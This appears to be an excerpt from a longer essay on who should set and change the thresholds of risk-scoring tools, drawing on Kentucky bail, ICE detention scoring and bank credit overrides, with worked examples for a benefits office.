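Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, measured how such a label affected bail decisions in Kentucky. Court staff there scored each defendant on a checklist, mostly about criminal record, and told a judge by phone whether the risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24). In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. The scoring stayed the same, and a judge could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

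Lenient decisions rose by about half among low-risk and moderate-risk cases, although judges could already hear the risk levels and a recommendation that only passed on information should have changed very little. Part of the rise came from the law also obliging judges to consider the risk levels, which some hadn't been doing. To separate the two effects, Albright looked at the border between low and moderate risk, where the level changed but the recommendation didn't, and estimated that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the rest, the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the threshold, for example from 30 in 100 cases to between 39 and 42.

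Albright argues that the recommendation protects judges from blame. If a judge follows it and releases someone who is then rearrested, the judge can blame the legislature. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit the possibility that judges read the new law as an instruction.

The legislature had made a large policy choice. Before the law, judges had been lenient in 32% of cases, whereas leniency was now the recommendation in 90%. To match existing practice, legislators would have had to set the cutoff at 4 points instead of 14.

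McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model the recommendation as a default that is costly to leave. The person deciding suffers an extra personal loss if she departs from it and turns out to be wrong. Suppose a clerk expects trouble from her manager if she pays an invalid claim marked "refuse", and this trouble weighs as much with her as 3 units of harm. Her own threshold for refusing is then

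4 / (4 + 1 + 3) = 0.5

The office's official threshold for refusing a claim is 0.8, whatever the label. If the reviewer reads the fruit picker's contract and still thinks there is a 60% chance that the claim is invalid, she ought to pay, but she will refuse. If the label had been "pay", and a wrongful refusal would have caused her the same trouble, her threshold would have been (4 + 3)/(4 + 3 + 1), or about 0.88.

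McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that software should give the cautious recommendation less often if people are afraid to depart from it, and give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. For example, the office could put "refuse" on claims scored 0.97 and leave those at 0.85 unmarked. The clerk would lose some information but would weigh her own evidence without fear of going against a label. The work is theoretical and doesn't test either remedy on real clerks. Its basic model also assumes that the designer and the clerk otherwise weigh the two errors in the same way.

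### How the US immigration agency removed "release"

That assumption failed at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Since 2012 the agency has used the Risk Classification Assessment, a tool that recommends whether to detain people while their immigration cases proceed. It rates each person's danger to the public and risk of flight as low, medium or high. Originally it could recommend release, detention with bond, detention without bond, or leaving the choice to a supervisor, who made the final decision in every case.

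For *Punishing with Impunity* (2021), Koulish and Evans obtained the tool's rules through freedom-of-information requests and counted 19 changes between 2012 and 2016. In January 2014, for example, ICE lowered the top of the low-danger range from 4 points to 3, and the start of the high range from 12 to 9. Two recent traffic offences came to 4 points, so a driver with that record moved from low danger to medium. If the driver's flight risk was low, the recommendation changed from release to a supervisor's decision. ICE loosened the flight-risk ranges at the same time, so the revision wasn't harsher for everyone.

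ICE told its field offices that the revision would bring the tool closer to the decisions staff were already making, so that supervisors would override it less often. Koulish and Evans object that the officers were now training the tool. This is a good objection because an agency can always reduce overrides by copying its staff, whether or not the staff are right. The staff's decisions weren't a stable standard either. *The Human Factor*, a study of 1.4 million ICE cases from the same years, found that officers' disagreement with the tool varied with the electoral cycle.

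In 2015 ICE stopped its risk assessment tool from recommending bond, and on 5 June 2017 it stopped the tool from recommending release. That left only detention, which is like setting the threshold for detention below the lowest possible score. ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* reports that the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, said the change aligned the tool with a presidential order against "catch and release".

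*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compares decisions made just before and just after that date. ICE had also cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, so the tool now recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. Releases, including release on bond, fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%. Officers departed from the tool's recommendations only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they ordered a release.

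When the tool could still recommend release, officers rejected that recommendation well over half the time, but they almost never rejected a recommendation to detain. So the tool's recommendations affected decisions mainly by giving officers who were willing to release somebody a reason to do it.

ICE changed the flight-risk scores at the same time, so Hausman can't tell how much of the fall came from the missing label. The effect may also be larger for ICE officers than for judges, because officers work in a hierarchy and answer to supervisors, while judges are independent.

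It is fair to argue that senior officials should set the policy, because an elected president had ordered stricter detention and officials were entitled to carry out the order. That argument doesn't justify keeping a risk assessment that no longer allowed for low risk, or making the change where outsiders couldn't see it. The NYCLU, a civil-liberties group, had to sue ICE for the data that showed how rare release had become in New York.

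### How lenders fix a cutoff and track exceptions

Lenders also let staff depart from a score, but they have a better way of learning from those departures. FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter written in 2007 for examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank supervisor, describes the practice for credit cards. The bank normally refuses credit below a cutoff score, which managers choose by comparing the revenue from approving more people with the cost of the extra bad accounts. Some banks add a review band, a range of scores in which staff review the application.

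The bank's calculation includes the harm of refusing a good borrower only as revenue the bank loses. A family that needs the credit to repair its car might set a different cutoff.

Staff make a low-side override when they approve someone who scored below the cutoff, and a high-side override when they refuse someone who met it. The two need separate counts. If staff make 200 of each, the number of approvals is the same as if they had always followed the cutoff, and a manager who looks only at that number won't notice the 400 overrides. If nearly all the overrides are on the low side, staff probably think the cutoff is too strict.

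Managers can then partly check whether staff are right. Suppose 10% of borrowers at a bank's cutoff default, but only 8% of those approved through low-side overrides do. Either the cutoff is too strict or staff are good at choosing exceptions. The bank could find out which by approving some low-scoring applicants at random, but according to the FDIC chapter, lending to people just to improve a model is too expensive. High-side overrides are even harder to judge because the bank can't see whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, just as bail judges can't see what the defendants they detained would have done if released.

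The chapter says managers should review how overrides perform, and warns that a high volume of overrides is "equivalent to having no cut-off score". It allows for a temporary rise while staff learn to trust a new system. ICE had the same kind of information in 2014, but it adjusted its tool to match its officers' decisions more closely without first showing that their overrides were correct.

American supervisors have since become less prescriptive. In 1997 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, advised them to specify who may override a credit score and under what circumstances, and its examiners listed excessive overrides among the problems they had seen. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew that guidance in April and announced broader principles. Supervisors will not criticize a bank for failing to follow the new principles, which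 don't cover generative or agentic AI.

### Who should have control

Setting a threshold requires deciding how bad each type of error is and working out which score corresponds to that judgement. Most of the candidates for setting it are suited to only one of these tasks.

A vendor of scoring software has usually seen far more cases than any one customer, so its default threshold may rest on better data than the customer could collect. But the vendor doesn't bear the harm, and its data may describe people unlike the customer's. In the FDIC's example, a credit bureau's chart predicts one bad account in 20 at a certain score, but the bank finds five in 20. Vendors sometimes refuse to disclose their formulas. And if customers just apply the vendor's setting, the vendor may legally be making the decision, as the EU's Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case.

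The organisation's own data team can check calibration and predict the effects of each threshold better than anyone else. Its typical mistake is to treat the choice as technical and pick the threshold that scores best on a standard measure such as accuracy.

Front-line managers know the cases and how much work their staff can handle, but knowing the workload can tempt them to set the threshold to reduce it. If clerks review every proposed refusal, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 cuts their reading from 7,000 files to 3,000 and saves about 670 hours a year. The office also pays 3,400 more invalid claims, though no one has decided that wrongful refusals are worse than it had thought. A manager under the opposite pressure, such as a target for catching fraud, would lower the threshold for equally bad reasons.

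Senior officials are better placed to choose the ratio, because they answer both for the budget and for the people the office refuses. But they might change it quietly to suit a political aim, as happened at ICE.

A legislature has the strongest claim to make value judgements for the public, and it has to make them in the open. But it legislates slowly, and somebody else defines the words it uses. Kentucky's law, for example, tied its recommendation to "low" and "moderate" risk. An agency that could redraw those levels could have changed the policy without going back to the legislature, much as ICE redrew its own ranges. A law that fixed a score would go out of date whenever the agency replaced its model. Legislators would do better to fix the ratio, or a range for it, and require the agency to report both kinds of error. Regulators can then check the agency's work, as bank examiners do,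 without choosing a cutoff for every organisation they supervise.

The people affected know about harms that others have to guess at. A claimant can explain that she will lose the flat if she is refused in November, whereas the office's figure of 4 is a made-up average. But claimants' interests differ. Some want faster payment, and others have had to repay money they had already spent. The taxpayers who fund the office also have an interest. The claimants with the most to lose may be the least able to attend a consultation. But if claimants have no role, they are left with the courts, which are slow. After the lawsuit in New York, ICE agreed in 2022 to make individual custody decisions. In March 2025, lawyers for the detainees alleged that the local office had again detained 99.8% of people over 14 months, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025).

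In the benefits office, a senior official should probably set the ratio within limits from the legislature, after hearing from claimants. The data team would then turn the ratio into a threshold. Front-line managers could propose changes and halt refusals in an emergency, but not change the threshold themselves. The vendor would supply the score and evidence of its accuracy.

### When the scores drift

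Even if nobody changes a threshold, it can become less predictive over time. The FDIC chapter lists economic change, population shifts and new markets among the reasons this happens to models and cutoffs.

Suppose the government raises the income limit for the benefit, which halves the odds that a claim at any given score is invalid, but the office hasn't updated its software. At a score of 0.85, the odds fall from about 5.7 to 1 to about 2.8 to 1, so only 74% of claims are now invalid, too few to justify a refusal. The software still refuses all 4,000, including about 1,040 valid ones instead of 600.

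By leaving the threshold at 0.8, the office has in effect changed its ratio from 4 to 2. A score of 0.8 now corresponds to real odds of 2 to 1, so the office is acting as though a wrongful refusal were only twice as bad as a wrongful payment. To keep the ratio at 4, it could raise the threshold to about 0.89, a score with nominal odds of 8 to 1, or recalibrate the scores so that 0.8 means 80% again and keep the threshold at 0.8.

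Either correction restores the policy that officials chose, so the data team should be able to make it without asking them to reconsider the ratio. But the correction would reverse thousands of decisions, so the team still has to tell the officials about it. Otherwise someone could present a change of policy as maintenance.

Drift can be hard to notice. Banks compare predicted with actual defaults, but it may take a long time for enough accounts to go bad, so in the meantime they also compare the model with other sources of data. Checking that today's applicants resemble those in the original data wouldn't help the benefits office, because the rule has changed, not the claimants. The office would find out from an audit of refusals, or sooner if the people who draft the rules told the people who run the software.

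### Letting the system adjust itself

Software could also move the threshold automatically. An office that reviews its threshold once a year could wrongly refuse hundreds of people before it reacted to the new income limit, whereas software could react within weeks.

Card lenders already use something similar for existing accounts. Their "adaptive control systems" help managers set credit limits and collect debts, and test a new strategy on some accounts while the old one continues on the rest. The FDIC chapter calls the new strategy the challenger and the old one the champion. It also describes moving the cutoff to keep losses at a target rate as one of the most common and easiest responses to a worsening model.

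Setting the target needs as much care as setting the threshold. At present about 9% of the benefits office's payments are wrongful. Suppose an official sets the software a modest-sounding target of keeping that share below 5%. Refusing the claims at 0.50 reduces it only to 5.2%, so the software also refuses the 15,000 claims at 0.20. That brings wrongful payments down to 2%, but the software now wrongly refuses 16,690 people. The target requires treating a wrongful refusal as less than a quarter as bad as a wrongful payment, although no one chose that weighting.

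It would be safer to fix the ratio and let the software adjust only for drift, using audited cases. Even then, it could react to chance. If the office audits six refusals a week at 0.85, two or more of them will be valid in about 22% of weeks although nothing has changed. Software that adjusted to each week's sample would start paying the whole group, then stop again. To avoid this, it would need several months of results before it acted, which would lose some of the speed of automatic adjustment.

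The threshold also depends on what data the software learns from. If it learns only from payments, it gets no data showing that a refused claim was valid, and so no basis for loosening the threshold. If it learns from clerks' overrides, it may repeat ICE's 2014 mistake every night, without anyone writing a memo.

Organisations can limit automatic adjustment of the threshold by requiring a person to approve any adjustment that changes more than a set number of decisions. This would protect claimants better than a limit on the threshold itself, because a small move can change more decisions than a large one. Moving the office's threshold from 0.55 to 0.84 changes no decisions, but moving it from 0.84 to 0.86 changes 4,000.

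### A procedure for changing the threshold

Suppose a claimants' group persuades the office that refusals often lead to eviction, and an official proposes raising the ratio from 4 to 9 and the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9. She should first put the new ratio and her reasons in writing, so that others can dispute them.

The data team then tests the proposal on last year's audited claims. Wrongful refusals would fall from 690 to 90, and wrongful payments would rise from 8,400 to 11,800. At the new ratio, total harm would fall from 14,610 units to 12,610, so the change looks worthwhile.

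The effects by group lead to a different conclusion. The new threshold would pay 4,000 more claims, half of them from seasonal workers:

| Claims scored 0.85 | Valid claims newly paid | Invalid claims newly paid | Harm avoided at a ratio of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal workers | 560 | 1,440 | 3,600 |
| Everyone else | 40 | 1,960 | −1,600 |

All the benefit comes from seasonal workers, and for everyone else the change does harm even at the higher ratio. The office should therefore correct how the software scores seasonal income before changing the threshold.

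A test on past scores can't predict how staff will respond to new labels, so the office also has to compare final decisions by group. In an earlier version of the Kentucky study, Albright (2024) found that the recommendation widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores. The main reason was that judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often.

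If a case for the change remains, one named person should approve it, preferably not the official who proposed it or anyone whose targets it would help. The office can then run the new threshold silently for a few weeks, recording the decisions it would have produced, before applying it to a random tenth of claims. The silent run harms nobody, but the live trial gives different answers to people with identical claims. That is easier to defend when more people are paid under the new threshold than when more are refused. If the new threshold is stricter, a clerk should check each additional refusal during the trial.

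The approver should also decide in advance what result would end the trial, and the data team should keep the old settings ready. After the team restores them, people whom the office refused under the failed threshold will still be without money, so the office also has to reopen their claims.

Finally, the office should publish what it changed, when, who approved it, the ratio behind it, and the errors it expected and later found. This would help fraudsters little, because knowing that the threshold is 0.8 is of little use to someone who can't find out his own score, and the office can keep the details of the model private. The same record should cover changes to labels, risk levels and the list of possible recommendations, because ICE made its most important change without moving a threshold.
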